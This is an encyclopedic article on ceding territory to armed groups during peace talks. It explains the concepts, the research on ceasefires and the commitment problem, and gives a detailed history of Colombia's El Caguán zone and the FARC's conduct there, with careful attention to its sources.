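# Territory ceded to insurgents during peace talks and how it was used

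## What ceding territory in peace talks means

Governments in talks with an armed group they cannot defeat have sometimes withdrawn their forces from part of the country and left the group there with its weapons. Colombia did so from 1998 to 2002 for the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla group that dates from the 1960s. Pakistan made a series of such deals from 2004 with militants along its Afghan border, and Mexico has left the Zapatista rebels in parts of the state of Chiapas since 1994. Opponents argue that the government gains a few months of quiet and ends up with a stronger enemy. Defenders reply that the government often did not hold the ground it gave up.

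*Enclave* is the general term for an area where a government agrees not to use force against an armed group that stays there with its weapons. Most civil wars also have valleys and jungles that the army avoids because it would lose men there, but these are not enclaves, because the army can return at any time without breaking an agreement.

An enclave also differs from a ceasefire. *Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) defines a ceasefire as any arrangement in which at least one side commits to stop the violence, temporarily or permanently. An enclave restricts the government only inside a boundary, and the war may continue outside it, as it did in Colombia after 1998. Clayton and colleagues treat stopping the violence and settling the dispute as separate processes that affect each other. An enclave is part of both, because it halts the state's attacks in one place and can give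 the negotiators somewhere to meet.

### Three forms

The largest enclaves are demilitarised zones, from which a government withdraws its soldiers, and sometimes its police, so that the two sides can negotiate there. Colombians call this a *zona de distensión* (roughly, a zone for easing tension) or a *despeje* (clearance). A table in *Historia de los procesos de diálogo y negociación en Colombia*, by the Colombian research foundation Fundación Ideas para la Paz, puts the FARC's 1998 zone at 42,139 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Switzerland. The army left all of it, and the government suspended arrest warrants against FARC members.

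In its deals in Waziristan, a mountainous district on the Afghan border, Pakistan instead agreed to withdraw troops and checkpoints. In North Waziristan in September 2006, the government promised to end its air and ground attacks, and the army agreed to hand its checkpoints to a tribal force. The militants promised, among other things, to stop crossing into Afghanistan. The agreement was itself a local settlement and did not set aside a site for national peace talks. The state's main concession was to give up its armed presence on the roads.

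A disarmament camp is a far smaller, supervised site where fighters gather to hand in their weapons by an agreed date. In March 1989 about 900 members of the M-19, a Colombian guerrilla movement, began to assemble at Santo Domingo, in the south-western department of Cauca. According to Fundación Ideas para la Paz, the armed forces stayed in the area but carried out no operations, and a commission from the Socialist International, a worldwide association of left-wing parties, was to check the disarmament. The M-19 gave up its weapons under a political agreement of 9 March 1990.

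Unlike a camp, which is meant to close, a zone for talks stays open as long as the talks continue, so a group that finds the zone useful has a reason to prolong them.

### The demilitarised zone in humanitarian law

"Demilitarised zone" also has a legal meaning, and it fits most of these places badly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the treaties that limit what armies may do in war. Under article 60 of the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, the two sides create a demilitarised zone by express agreement, spoken or written, and neither may then extend its military operations there against the terms. The zone should normally meet four conditions:

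- all combatants, mobile weapons and mobile military equipment have left;
- nobody makes hostile use of the fixed military installations;
- neither the authorities nor the population commit hostile acts;
- all activity linked to the military effort has stopped.

Police may stay to keep order. If one side materially breaches these conditions, the other is released from its obligations and the zone loses its status, but civilians there keep the ordinary protections of the laws of war.

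The treaty assumes an area that both sides' fighters have left. In the enclaves of Colombia and Pakistan, the government's army left but the insurgents stayed. The zone that Croatia and Yugoslavia agreed to in 1991 around the hospital at Osijek is closer to the legal model. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, that zone was open to the sick and wounded, visiting relatives, elderly people, young children and their mothers, pregnant women, and hospital staff.

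Protocol I covers wars between states. Customary law extends the ban on attacking an agreed demilitarised zone to civil wars, but a government and a guerrilla group that want an enclave with armed men in it must write most of their own rules. They must decide what counts as a breach and who establishes that one has happened. Establishing breaches is the task of *verification*, in which an outside body with access to the area checks that each side keeps the terms. Article 60 leaves verification largely to the parties, who are to lay down methods of supervision "if necessary".

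### Why governments grant enclaves and groups ask for them

A government that expects to win within the year has little reason to cede ground. *Costs and Cover* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) examined ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 2020 and found that they were more likely when violence was intense, when civilian harm was high, when the parties lacked international support, and when leaders had political cover, for instance from ongoing mediation. The data concern ceasefires in general. Ceding territory is a more visible concession than holding fire, so a government would probably need at least as much pressure or cover before agreeing to it.

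Governments also cede territory for practical reasons. Guerrilla commanders are wanted men, and they will not come to talks in the capital if they expect to be arrested or killed. They can attend more safely in an area the army has left, and the government's envoys can then meet the people who give the orders.

Governments sometimes cede territory only to get captives back. In May 1997, Colombia withdrew its troops from 13,161 square kilometres around Cartagena del Chairá, in the south, because the FARC was holding 70 soldiers. Fundación Ideas para la Paz records that 5,000 troops left, officials met the FARC for five days, and the group freed the soldiers about two weeks later. The area stayed clear of troops for 32 days, and the two sides held no peace negotiations in that time.

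An enclave's first attraction for insurgents is safety. The group's leaders can sleep in the same place each night, and its fighters can rest without fear of an air raid. An enclave also brings recognition, because a government that withdraws its army at a group's request has treated that group as more than a gang, and residents can see that.

A group also gains time, which it can use in very different ways. Sticher and Vuković (2021) argue in *Bargaining in intrastate conflicts* that leaders' aims shift during a war. Early on they want a military advantage, later a stronger position at the negotiating table, and finally a settlement, and they may use a ceasefire for any of these aims. In the paper's account, some of the aims reduce violence and others fuel it. If that is right, two groups can sign the same agreement for opposite purposes, and a group's purpose can change over the years.

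Scholars disagree about when a ceasefire does more good than harm. *Does Violence End* (Yamada 2026), a student research paper at the University of Toronto, describes two positions. Saadia Touval favoured early ceasefires because they save lives immediately. Sophie Mahieu argued for waiting until the outline of a political settlement is visible, since a premature ceasefire can give the parties time to rearm and less reason to compromise. Enclaves for talks come early almost by definition, because the parties have not yet settled anything, while disarmament camps generally come late.

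### The commitment problem

Political scientists call the difficulty underlying that dispute the *commitment problem*: it is hard to trust a promise that the other side will have reason to break once it is stronger. The problem can arise even when both sides are sincere. A rebel leader may intend to disarm in two years, and the government may intend to let him live in peace afterwards. But each can foresee a day when breaking the promise would be advantageous, and each knows that the other can too.

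The standard account for civil wars is *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, by the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997). She found that between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended at the bargaining table, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. Seventeen of her forty-one civil wars saw formal peace negotiations, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire, so lack of contact does not explain the gap. Walter argues that the trouble comes after the talks, when the parties to a civil war have to merge into one country with one army. A side that gives up its weapons can then neither enforce the terms nor survive an attack. Two states that make peace keep their armies, so if one cheats, the other is not much worse off than before.

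She argues that careful design does not remove the danger. Even if a group disarms in small steps, at some step it can no longer defend itself, and its opponent need only wait until then. A plan that is 95 percent safe may still seem unacceptable to people who would die in the other 5 percent of cases. New joint institutions reassure nobody at first because former enemies staff them.

Walter proposes that an outside power guarantee both sides' safety during the transition. That power needs its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish a side that breaks the terms, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. In her cases, talks succeeded whenever a third party agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none did. However, the pattern rests on few wars, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold.

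An enclave lets the group talk without disarming, which spares it the risk Walter describes but puts a risk on the state instead. The government stops attacking now in exchange for good conduct later, and if the group recruits and trains in the meantime, its promise is worth less each month. A settlement of the usual kind still requires the hard step of disarming at the end, when the group may have more to give up than when it started. A disarmament camp puts the danger back on the fighters, who are in one known place within the army's reach and about to surrender their rifles, so it makes sense that several of Colombia's camps had provision for foreign observers.

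### How to judge what an enclave did

Each case raises two questions about the group's behaviour. One is whether the group showed *restraint*, meaning that it carried out fewer attacks, abductions and killings, inside and outside the enclave, than it otherwise would have. The other is whether it pursued *rearmament*, meaning that it used the enclave to recruit, train, earn money, store weapons or prepare attacks. A group can do both, since it can hold back from attacks for a year precisely because it is training its men.

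An insurgent group's conduct inside ceded territory needs to be judged separately from its conduct outside. Battles with the army will almost stop inside the territory because the army has left, so the drop is not evidence of goodwill. The group's treatment of residents there and its actions in the next district are better evidence of its intentions.

Yamada gives a reason to count every kind of violence. She compared the twelve months before and after ceasefires in civil wars between 1989 and 2020. Battles between state and rebels fell more sharply than other kinds of violence, especially fighting between non-state armed groups, and she found limited evidence of a general decline. A simple before-and-after comparison also tends to overstate a ceasefire's effect. If, as *Costs and Cover* found, the parties tend to stop fighting when the violence is at its worst, some of the fall would probably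 have happened anyway.

The hardest part is comparing what happened with what would have happened without the enclave. Many groups already held the territory when the government ceded it, and were already taxing, recruiting and keeping prisoners there. A list of crimes committed in the enclave therefore does not measure the effect of the concession, because some of them may have happened anyway.

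Suppose a group kidnaps 20 people a year in the districts around a future enclave, and 30 a year once the enclave opens. If the same group's kidnappings in similar districts far away rose from 20 to 28 over the same period, the enclave accounts for about two of the ten additional kidnappings. This comparison can mislead if the group holds captives from those distant districts inside the enclave, because the concession is then helping it there too. For most enclaves, nobody has good enough data for this calculation, and much of the testimony comes from armies and governments with an interest in the conclusion.

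The state can also use the pause to get stronger. Soldiers who leave an enclave can fight elsewhere, and a government that is not fighting in one region has time to recruit and to acquire helicopters. Colombia's army was rebuilding with American aid while the FARC had its zone. If both sides come out of a pause stronger, it matters which gained more, so an assessment has to count the state's gains as well as the rebels'.

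*The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War* (Clayton and Sticher) argues that a ceasefire's effect depends on both the bargaining problem the parties face and the provisions they agree on. The Colombian record fits this. *The Effects of Ceasefires in Colombian Peace Processes* (Ryland, Sagård and colleagues, 2018) found that ceasefires helped reduce deaths during the FARC's last talks with the government, but found no such trend in the earlier processes. The country and the main rebel group were the same, so no single conclusion about ceasefires would hold for both periods.

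Finally, the well-known cases are a poor sample, because journalists and historians pay more attention to an enclave that ends in bombing than to one that ends with insurgents handing in their rifles. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) counts 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020. Most are little known outside the countries concerned. Until recently, research relied largely on case studies and guidance for practitioners (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022, *Ceasefires in Civil Conflict*).

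The Colombian zone that people remember, ceded to the FARC in 1998, ended without an agreement, but it is not typical of the country's record. The table by Fundación Ideas para la Paz lists eleven zones, camps and clearances between 1989 and 2004, including this one. Of the other ten, seven ended with the group disarming, two ended with the release of captives, and one, for right-wing paramilitaries, was still open when the table stops. Summarising this record as nine successes in eleven would be just as misleading. The groups that disarmed were mostly small, with between 150 and 2,000 fighters where the table gives a number, and most had entered their camps for the stated purpose of demobilising. They are little evidence of what a large, undefeated army that has not decided to demobilise will do with territory.

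## El Caguán, Colombia: how the zone was granted, run and ended

Andrés Pastrana won Colombia's presidency in June 1998 and, before taking office, promised the FARC that he would withdraw state forces from part of the south. The zone became known as El Caguán, after San Vicente del Caguán, one of its five municipalities. Pastrana ordered it for 90 days, but it lasted about 1,200, and the two sides did not sign even a ceasefire in that time.

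### Why Pastrana ceded the territory

Pastrana inherited a war that was going badly. *El Caguán*, by the Colombian peace institute Indepaz, recounts how a scandal over drug money in the campaign of his predecessor, Ernesto Samper, consumed the government while the guerrillas grew stronger through a series of heavy blows against the armed forces. The FARC kept many of the men it captured. According to a decree of June 2001, it held more than 400 soldiers and police, though it may have captured some of them after the zone opened. The decree appears in *Hechos de Paz XIX*, the government's collection of legal texts from the process, by the Oficina del Alto Comisionado para la Paz.

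In October 1997 about ten million Colombians voted for a "mandate for peace", according to Pastrana's presidential address *Palabras a los colombianos* (20 February 2002). Pastrana narrowly lost the first round of the 1998 election to Horacio Serpa, and Indepaz attributes his second-round win to the peace issue. Before the run-off, his envoy Víctor G. Ricardo met the FARC's leader, Manuel Marulanda. As president-elect, Pastrana met Marulanda himself and agreed to the zone, which the army would have to leave.

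Tokatlian (2004) argues in *Una reflexión en torno a Colombia, 1999-2002* that at the start Pastrana had an election tactic but no strategy, and that the FARC, encouraged by its advances between 1995 and 1998, still wanted national power.

The zone also had a precedent in 1997, when the army withdrew from Cartagena del Chairá and the FARC freed captured soldiers in return. The FARC had announced in September 1996 that it was willing to release them, and a Central American parliamentarian, Manuel Conde Orellana, mediated. According to Fundación Ideas para la Paz, before meeting the guerrillas the government confirmed that its troops had left. Each side had thus seen the other keep its part of a bargain. But the 1998 zone was three times the size, and it was granted for talks rather than for a single act that everyone could see the FARC complete.

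In *Gobierno autoriza despeje en cinco municipios*, Pastrana (1998) explained the decision to the country on 14 October. He argued that the clearance would create a climate of trust, and that he and the FARC already agreed that Colombia was unjust and that drug trafficking had to end. He asked the FARC to negotiate sincerely but named no specific act that it had to perform in return.

### The terms

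The legal basis for the zone was Law 418, which Congress passed in December 1997 under Pastrana's predecessor, Samper. Article 8 let the government negotiate with an illegal armed group once it had recognised the group's "political character". The president could decide where the army and police would operate, as long as he did not infringe local people's rights. He could also agree with the group on "precise and determined" zones where its members would stay temporarily and the authorities would not carry out arrest warrants against them.

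Pastrana used these powers in Resolution 85 of 14 October 1998, which opened the dialogue, recognised the FARC's political character and established the zone from 7 November 1998 to 7 February 1999. Four of the five municipalities, La Macarena, La Uribe, Mesetas and Vista Hermosa, were in the department of Meta. The fifth, San Vicente del Caguán, was in Caquetá. The zone existed for the "exclusive purpose" of holding peace talks.

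The resolution did not mention a withdrawal. Pastrana separately ordered the whole *fuerza pública*, police as well as soldiers, out of the zone. The immunity from arrest protected only people who were lawfully taking part in the talks, so the government issued further resolutions to cover other FARC members who attended particular meetings, such as the opening ceremony of January 1999. Arrest warrants for the remaining fighters stayed valid, but the state had no police in the zone to serve them.

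The first dispute was over the Cazadores Battalion, which the government wanted to keep at its base in San Vicente and the FARC insisted must leave. Ricardo, by then High Commissioner for Peace, gave way without consulting the military command. The two sides did not set a date for the opening of the talks, 7 January 1999, until mid-December, when two-thirds of the original 90 days had passed. Pastrana travelled to San Vicente for the ceremony but sat beside an empty chair because Marulanda stayed away, citing a plot to kill him.

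The rest of the civilian state remained. Elected mayors kept their posts, and in February 2001 the government made the five municipalities a priority for social spending. But for six months the municipalities had no police force. In May 1999 Pastrana authorised the mayors to recruit a *Cuerpo Cívico de Convivencia*, a civic police corps of residents "of irreproachable conduct" that answered to the mayors and had support from the National Police. Two citizens who sued to annul the zone argued, probably correctly, that the corps had no coercive power over heavily armed guerrillas.

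### What the terms left out

Resolution 85 did not establish a ceasefire inside or outside the zone. It did not limit the fighters or weapons the FARC could bring in, and it set no rules for how the group should treat residents. The only restriction on the FARC was the clause stating that the zone was for holding talks. Every complaint about the group's conduct therefore became an argument about whether that conduct was compatible with talks, which only the president could settle.

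On 6 September 2001 the Consejo de Estado, Colombia's highest administrative court, rejected a suit against the zone. One of the two plaintiffs was Harold Bedoya, a retired general who in 1996 had publicly ruled out withdrawing troops from any area for talks. They listed kidnappings, roadblocks and the recruitment of children in the zone. The judges reasoned that crimes committed after the zone was created could not make its creation unlawful, and that ending it was a decision for the president.

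The government promised outside verification of the zone but never delivered it. Pastrana and Marulanda agreed on an international commission in May 1999, and Resolution 39, in June, described it as already established. The commission was to act as verifier for as long as the zone lasted, meet at least every three months, and report on how the zone was working, so that the government could prevent its use for other purposes. Ten countries did form a commission in April 2001: Canada, Cuba, France, Italy, Mexico, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Venezuela. According to Fundación Ideas para la Paz, its task was to "overcome any inconvenience that might arise", which describes mediation more than inspection. In December 2001 Pastrana was still asking Marulanda for international verification, according to his address of 14 January 2002. When he renewed the zone for the last time, the two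 sides had still not decided what form verification would take.

### Eleven extensions

The talks moved slowly. By May 1999 the two sides had a common agenda, and they later held televised public hearings that, by Indepaz's count, drew more than 25,000 delegates. Tokatlian points out that the agenda's ten themes contained over a hundred questions. Settling one a month would have taken more than eight years. The two sides also disagreed about whether reforms should come before peace, as the FARC wanted, or after it, as the government wanted.

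The zone, meanwhile, kept running out. Pastrana extended it eleven times, counting the resolution of June 1999 that formally established it anew.

| Decision | New expiry | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 1999 | early May 1999 | The FARC had frozen the talks in January over the paramilitaries |
| 7 May 1999 | early June 1999 | The two sides had just agreed the common agenda |
| 4 June 1999 | 7 December 1999 | The defence minister had resigned nine days earlier |
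| 1 December 1999 | 7 June 2000 | Six-month renewal with no new terms |
| 6 June 2000 | 7 December 2000 | The FARC had frozen the talks again in May |
| 6 December 2000 | 31 January 2001 | Eight-week renewal after two of six months |
| 31 January 2001 | 4 February 2001 | Stopgap |
| 4 February 2001 | 9 February 2001 | Stopgap, to allow a meeting with Marulanda |
| 9 February 2001 | 9 October 2001 | Los Pozos agreement |
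| 7 October 2001 | 20 January 2002 | San Francisco de la Sombra agreement |
| 20 January 2002 | 10 April 2002 | Timetable for a ceasefire |

The first open revolt came from inside the government when Rodrigo Lloreda, the defence minister who had co-signed Resolution 85, resigned on 26 May 1999 after Ricardo suggested that the zone might continue without a time limit. Indepaz reports that 14 officers resigned with him. According to another account, 18 generals offered to resign, but Pastrana accepted only Lloreda's resignation. General Fernando Tapias, the commander of the armed forces, then publicly backed the president, who gave the FARC another six months.

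Both sides also withheld talks as leverage. According to a chronology in The Irish Times' *Peace process in Colombia facing collapse*, the FARC suspended them in January 1999, May 2000 and October 2001, and the government did so in September 2000, when it accused the FARC of sheltering a hijacker. The FARC also boycotted the talks in the winter of 2000–2001. Pastrana complained that it had walked out on the day his commissioner was due to discuss ceasefire proposals.

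In January 2001 the FARC asked for an indefinite extension of the zone, which suggests that the deadlines put it under some pressure. Pastrana instead renewed the zone twice, for a few days each time, and demanded to meet Marulanda in person. His archive holds a speech dated 8 February 2001, *Palabras a los colombianos*, in which he announces that the meeting has failed, that he will not renew the zone, and that the security forces will return. He apparently never delivered it. The next day he and Marulanda reached the Los Pozos agreement, and he extended the zone by eight months.

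The one tangible result of Los Pozos was an exchange of sick prisoners. Under the June 2001 decree, Red Cross doctors would examine sick FARC prisoners and judges would suspend their detention, while the FARC would release sick soldiers and police. At San Francisco de la Sombra, in early October, the two sides agreed to discuss a truce immediately, before any other issue. Days later Pastrana renewed the zone for a little over three months, under a resolution that let him end it at any time.

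All the main agreements of these last years came within days of one of the zone's expiry dates. The threat of closing the zone could evidently move the FARC, but usually only to promise negotiations on some issue. Once Pastrana had signed the renewal, he had no further means of pressure until the next expiry date.

### The last crisis

On 11 October 2001 the government began requiring foreigners to get a permit before entering the zone. Six days later the FARC suspended the talks and demanded an end to military flights over the zone and army checkpoints around it. It said it would not discuss the truce without guarantees of safety. Pastrana maintained that the controls had not changed, but the permit for foreigners was new.

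More than three months of the new term passed in this way. On 10 January 2002 Pastrana gave the FARC two days to decide whether it would return to the talks. He found its answer insufficient and gave it 48 hours to leave the zone. The FARC announced that it would go. The army had up to 23,000 troops ready to enter, and the zone's roughly 100,000 civilians feared that paramilitaries would follow and take revenge on anyone who had dealt with the guerrillas. James LeMoyne, the envoy of the UN secretary-general, and diplomats from the ten countries spent the last hours with the rebel commanders. On 14 January the FARC publicly acknowledged that it did have guarantees in the zone, and Pastrana cancelled the deadline, six days before the zone's term was due to expire.

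Those six days produced a timetable, which Pastrana set out in an address on 20 January 2002. The two sides would produce a first draft on reducing the violence by 2 February, study each other's ceasefire proposals from 20 February, and sign first agreements by 7 April. Pastrana told Colombians that the process now had "dates and guarantors", which it had lacked before.

On 20 February, the day the study of the ceasefire proposals was to begin, FARC members hijacked a domestic airliner, forced it to land on a road, and kidnapped Senator Jorge Eduardo Gechem Turbay, who chaired the Senate's peace commission. The group now held five members of Congress. That evening Pastrana announced the end of the talks and the zone. He counted 117 attacks in the month since the timetable, including four car bombs and the destruction of 33 electricity pylons, and he displayed photographs from a military intelligence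 report on the FARC's use of the zone.

The troops went in almost immediately. Colombia Solidarity Campaign's *Stop the Bombing of the Demilitarized Zone*, a British appeal sympathetic to the FARC's case, protests that Pastrana spoke at nine in the evening and gave less than three hours' notice, although he had agreed in January to give 48. This timing is probably right, because Pastrana (2002), in *Celebración del cuadragésimo octavo aniversario de la Base Aérea*, praised the air force for acting from midnight. The promise of notice is harder to establish. Pastrana insisted that he had honoured the 48 hours, perhaps meaning the ultimatum in January, and the October resolution allowed him to end the zone whenever he chose.

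Pastrana could legally have closed the zone in an evening at any point. He took more than three years partly because the two sides negotiated only there, so closing it meant ending the talks on which he had, in his own words, staked his political capital. The resolutions did not provide for smaller penalties, such as shrinking the zone, readmitting the police to one town or suspending the terms for a month, and a single kidnapping or airstrip never looked like enough to justify returning to full-scale war. Delay also helped him militarily, because his armed forces were growing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, closing the zone carried less diplomatic risk. Crisis Group's *Colombia's Elusive Quest for Peace* (2002) found foreign governments almost unanimous in supporting the closure, though many of them had supported the talks.

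### Whom each side blamed

Pastrana blamed the failure entirely on the FARC. In his address of 20 February, he told Marulanda that he had kept his word and that Marulanda had turned the zone into "a den of kidnappers". But he also described the period as a success for the state. He claimed that the guerrillas had lost what popular support they had, that other countries now saw them for what they were, and that Colombia had the largest and best-equipped armed forces in its history. A FARC commander hearing the speech could reasonably have concluded that the government, too, had been using the talks to gain time.

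The FARC's news agency in Europe blamed Pastrana and "the intolerance of the oligarchy", according to *Colombia Attacks Rebel Zone As Leader's Patience*, a press report archived by the Media Awareness Project. The FARC did not deny the hijacking. Its longest-standing grievance was about the paramilitaries, right-wing armed groups that fought the guerrillas and killed people they took for guerrilla supporters. The FARC had frozen the talks over them within two weeks of the opening ceremony, and two years later it was still demanding that the government report on its actions against them. It also objected to Plan Colombia, an aid programme that received 1.3 billion dollars from the US Congress in 2000. Pastrana called both complaints pretexts.

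The FARC's complaint about the paramilitaries had substance, however the FARC used it. Tokatlian writes that the government did practically nothing against them, and that they grew from 4,000 armed men in 1998 to about 12,000 by the end of Pastrana's term. Crisis Group adds that some Colombian military commanders supported them. Guerrilla leaders therefore had reason to doubt that the state would protect their people if they disarmed. The FARC, meanwhile, refused to give up kidnapping, the humanitarian step the government wanted most.

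Both outside assessments find fault with both sides. Tokatlian argues that each came to the table to gain strength for the next stage of the war and, drawing on Walter's work, that they needed an outside guarantor but never had one. Crisis Group likewise observes that both sides kept experienced third parties from becoming closely involved. A guarantor could have judged disputes about the zone, but it is less clear that one could have produced a settlement when each side expected to be stronger in a year.

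### The zone the ELN did not get

Colombia's second guerrilla group, the National Liberation Army (ELN), asked for a zone of its own. It had some reason to expect one, because in November 1997 the Samper government had cleared a village in Antioquia so that the ELN could hand over two foreign election observers and a Colombian official it had kidnapped. In April 2000 Pastrana announced that he had agreed with the ELN on an "encounter zone" in southern Bolívar and in Yondó, Antioquia, but local protests and paramilitary opposition kept it from opening. Crisis Group's *Colombia: Prospects for Peace with the ELN* (2002) identifies the ELN's demand for a zone as the critical obstacle in the talks.

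The ELN was much smaller than the FARC and under sustained attack from the paramilitaries, and the government may have seen it as less of a danger. Its negotiators met the same High Commissioner for Peace, mostly in Cuba and Venezuela, in what Crisis Group describes as a sideshow to the talks in El Caguán. The ELN twice released large numbers of hostages without conditions, and the government did not respond adequately. The government never secured a ceasefire or a permanent end to kidnapping from the ELN. Crisis Group nevertheless judged peace with the ELN more feasible than peace with the FARC, which had received the larger concession.

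Álvaro Uribe, who succeeded Pastrana in August 2002, made a ceasefire a condition of any new negotiation and resumed confidential talks with the ELN in Cuba. That December Congress amended the law that had authorised the zone. An annotated text of *Ley 418 de 26 de Diciembre de 1997* shows that the heading of its chapter on talks no longer required the government to recognise an armed group's political character.

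## El Caguán, Colombia: what the FARC did with the zone

In the five municipalities the army left, the FARC ran a rough government, held hostages, executed people it suspected of working for its enemies, and recruited children. Witnesses confirm much of this, and FARC commanders admitted some of the killings. The evidence that the group trained fighters and planned attacks in the zone is weaker. UN figures provide little support for the common claim that the zone multiplied Colombia's coca crop.

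Much of the testimony about daily life in the zone comes from two human rights bodies. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Commander Manuel Marulanda* (2001) draws on interviews with residents and FARC commanders during a visit to the zone in May and June 2000. The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2002) covers 2001 and draws on field visits and complaints to the UN's Colombian office. It explicitly describes much of its material on the zone as "reports and complaints", so it is good evidence of what residents and officials alleged but weaker evidence of how often it happened.

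### Governing the residents

The FARC expelled the Attorney General's prosecutor from the zone in early 1999, according to *Let the Rebels Rule?*, Pérez-Cardona's economics thesis at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. Human Rights Watch confirms that prosecution staff left under threat. Raúl Reyes, a member of the FARC's top command, told its researchers that the group could not accept judges or prosecutors because of their "repressive" character. The ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints against the authorities, kept receiving reports of abuses but could not stop them.

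The FARC replaced the courts with complaints offices, called *oficinas*, where residents took civil disputes and requests to its senior members. The civic police corps, which was supposed to answer to the mayors, dealt with minor offences, and offenders usually paid a fine at one of these offices. Pérez-Cardona reports that the FARC picked half of the corps and had the final say over it. Ethnographers who worked in the area found that many residents regarded the FARC as an effective judge. In La Macarena, when neighbours could not settle a quarrel between two peasants, a woman asked where the guerrillas were, because she saw them as the authorities. But the FARC had driven out the courts, so residents' use of its offices is weak evidence that they would have chosen them.

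FARC rule could also be brutal. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights describes strict, authoritarian control over residents' lives. In Vista Hermosa, the FARC made more than 20,000 people take an AIDS test at the local hospital, and at least four who tested positive had to leave the area. It also detained people there, and executed some, for breaking its monopoly on buying and selling coca leaf. The civic police guarded several of these prisoners in the municipal jail. In 2001 the FARC also obstructed the ombudsman's work and used force to keep Horacio Serpa, by then a presidential candidate again, out of the zone.

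By a Colombian newspaper's count, which Pérez-Cardona cites, the FARC also built nearly 140 kilometres of road inside the zone, and it organised and paid for bridges, water tanks and schools. Some of the labour was forced. Vásquez, in *El medio y bajo Caguán*, a history of the neighbouring river region, writes that by this time the group was using coercion to build roads for military purposes. On the best-known road, the "transjojoy", which linked Meta, Guaviare and Caquetá, civilians worked long days as punishment for breaking guerrilla rules or, in the case of some men, for beating their wives.

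A Colombian organisation that studies displacement told Human Rights Watch that at least 3,700 people, about 4 percent of the population, left the zone in 1999. Some had received threats, while others feared that the FARC would recruit their children or accuse them of helping the paramilitaries. Two Catholic priests were among those the FARC ordered out that year.

### Killings

The strongest evidence of killings is a FARC commander's admission. According to records kept by the ombudsman's office, the commander, known as Joaquín, met its staff on 28 May 1999 and acknowledged that the group had killed eleven people: a young man who worked in a San Vicente bar, three members of a Gnostic Christian group, and seven others from the municipality of San Vicente.

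Human Rights Watch investigated three abductions that it suspected had ended in execution, and it received information about more than twenty other suspected executions. One of the three victims was Guillermo Lombana, aged sixteen. Armed men in uniform took him from outside his home in San Vicente on 16 April 1999, in front of his family. A few days later he appeared on national television, visibly frightened, and confessed to working for the paramilitaries. His father went from one commander to the next but never learned whether his son was alive. Joaquín told the ombudsman's staff that the FARC was prosecuting the boy. Human Rights Watch found no sign that the FARC had tried to give anyone it accused a fair trial.

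Two of the best-documented cases fall just outside the zone's limits. The bar worker, Juan de Jesús Ossa, disappeared on 3 November 1998, four days before the zone formally began. The FARC seized the Gnostics in May 1999 near Puerto Rico, a town outside the zone, where they were arranging to buy land. Prosecutors' figures imply that thirteen of them died, while the ombudsman named eleven. A commander reportedly told journalists that he had ordered their deaths to keep paramilitaries from entering the zone and derailing the peace process. The FARC was therefore already killing suspected informers before the zone began, and it also did so outside the boundary. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights adds that the group killed civilians in the areas bordering the zone to keep news from getting out, so a count limited to the five municipalities will be too low.

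In August 2000 the ombudsman announced that his staff had confirmed 22 abductions and 23 killings in the zone since its creation 21 months earlier. He did not attribute all of them to the FARC. The zone had some 90,000 residents, so the killings amount to about 14 a year per 100,000 people, while Colombia's overall homicide rate was then above 60. The two rates are not really comparable, because the ombudsman could confirm only the cases that someone dared to report, but they show that violence could have fallen overall despite the documented executions.

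The killing of Diego Turbay Cote, who chaired the peace commission in Colombia's lower house, damaged the talks more than any other. On 29 December 2000, gunmen stopped him and six companions outside Florencia, the capital of Caquetá, as they travelled to meet the FARC's leaders in the zone, and shot all seven in the head. The FARC denied responsibility, but prosecutors called the evidence against its Teófilo Forero column, the unit that had seized the Gnostics, "decisive".

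### Hostages and "Law 002"

Of the FARC's uses of the zone, holding hostages depended most directly on the concession, because the army could not come looking for them. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights describes several cases. On 15 July 2001 the FARC kidnapped Alan Jara, a former governor of Meta, and then held him in La Macarena. On 26 July it took sixteen people from an apartment building in Neiva, Huila, and brought them to the zone. It also seized three-year-old Andrés Felipe Navas in Bogotá and held him for a year and a half. Families from Huila had to negotiate ransoms with the FARC for relatives held in the zone. Human Rights Watch did not investigate these cases itself but considered the reports credible.

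In 2000 the FARC issued "Law 002", which required anyone in Colombia with assets of a million dollars or more to pay it a "tax" or risk being kidnapped. It did take people hostage on the ground that they had not paid. Pérez-Cardona sees this "law" and a companion one on administrative corruption as products of the zone, because having so many commanders in one place for the first time allowed the group to turn the varying practices of its local units into common rules.

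It is doubtful that the zone increased the number of kidnappings, since guerrillas could evidently kidnap on the same scale without one. País Libre, a Colombian organisation that tracked kidnappings, attributed 701 to the FARC in 2000 and 714 in the first eleven months of 2001. In the same eleven months it attributed 875 to the ELN, a much smaller group that never obtained a zone. The zone did give the FARC a place to hold people for months or years, where their relatives could come to bargain.

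Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under the 2016 peace accord, later examined kidnapping as a policy of the whole FARC. In January 2021 it charged eight former FARC leaders with war crimes and crimes against humanity for taking more than 21,000 hostages. The leaders accepted responsibility a few months later. The charges establish that the high command knew about the kidnappings, but they cover the entire country over more than two decades and do not show how much the zone contributed.

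### Recruiting children

The ombudsman's office had a list of fourteen children whose families said the FARC had recruited them in the zone in 1999. The youngest was an eleven-year-old girl. Human Rights Watch visited several of the families and confirmed that five of the children had joined, one of whom had since left. Relatives of a sixth said the child had never joined. The list was also incomplete, since a woman who campaigned for the children's return said she knew the names of more than a hundred minors from San Vicente in the FARC's ranks.

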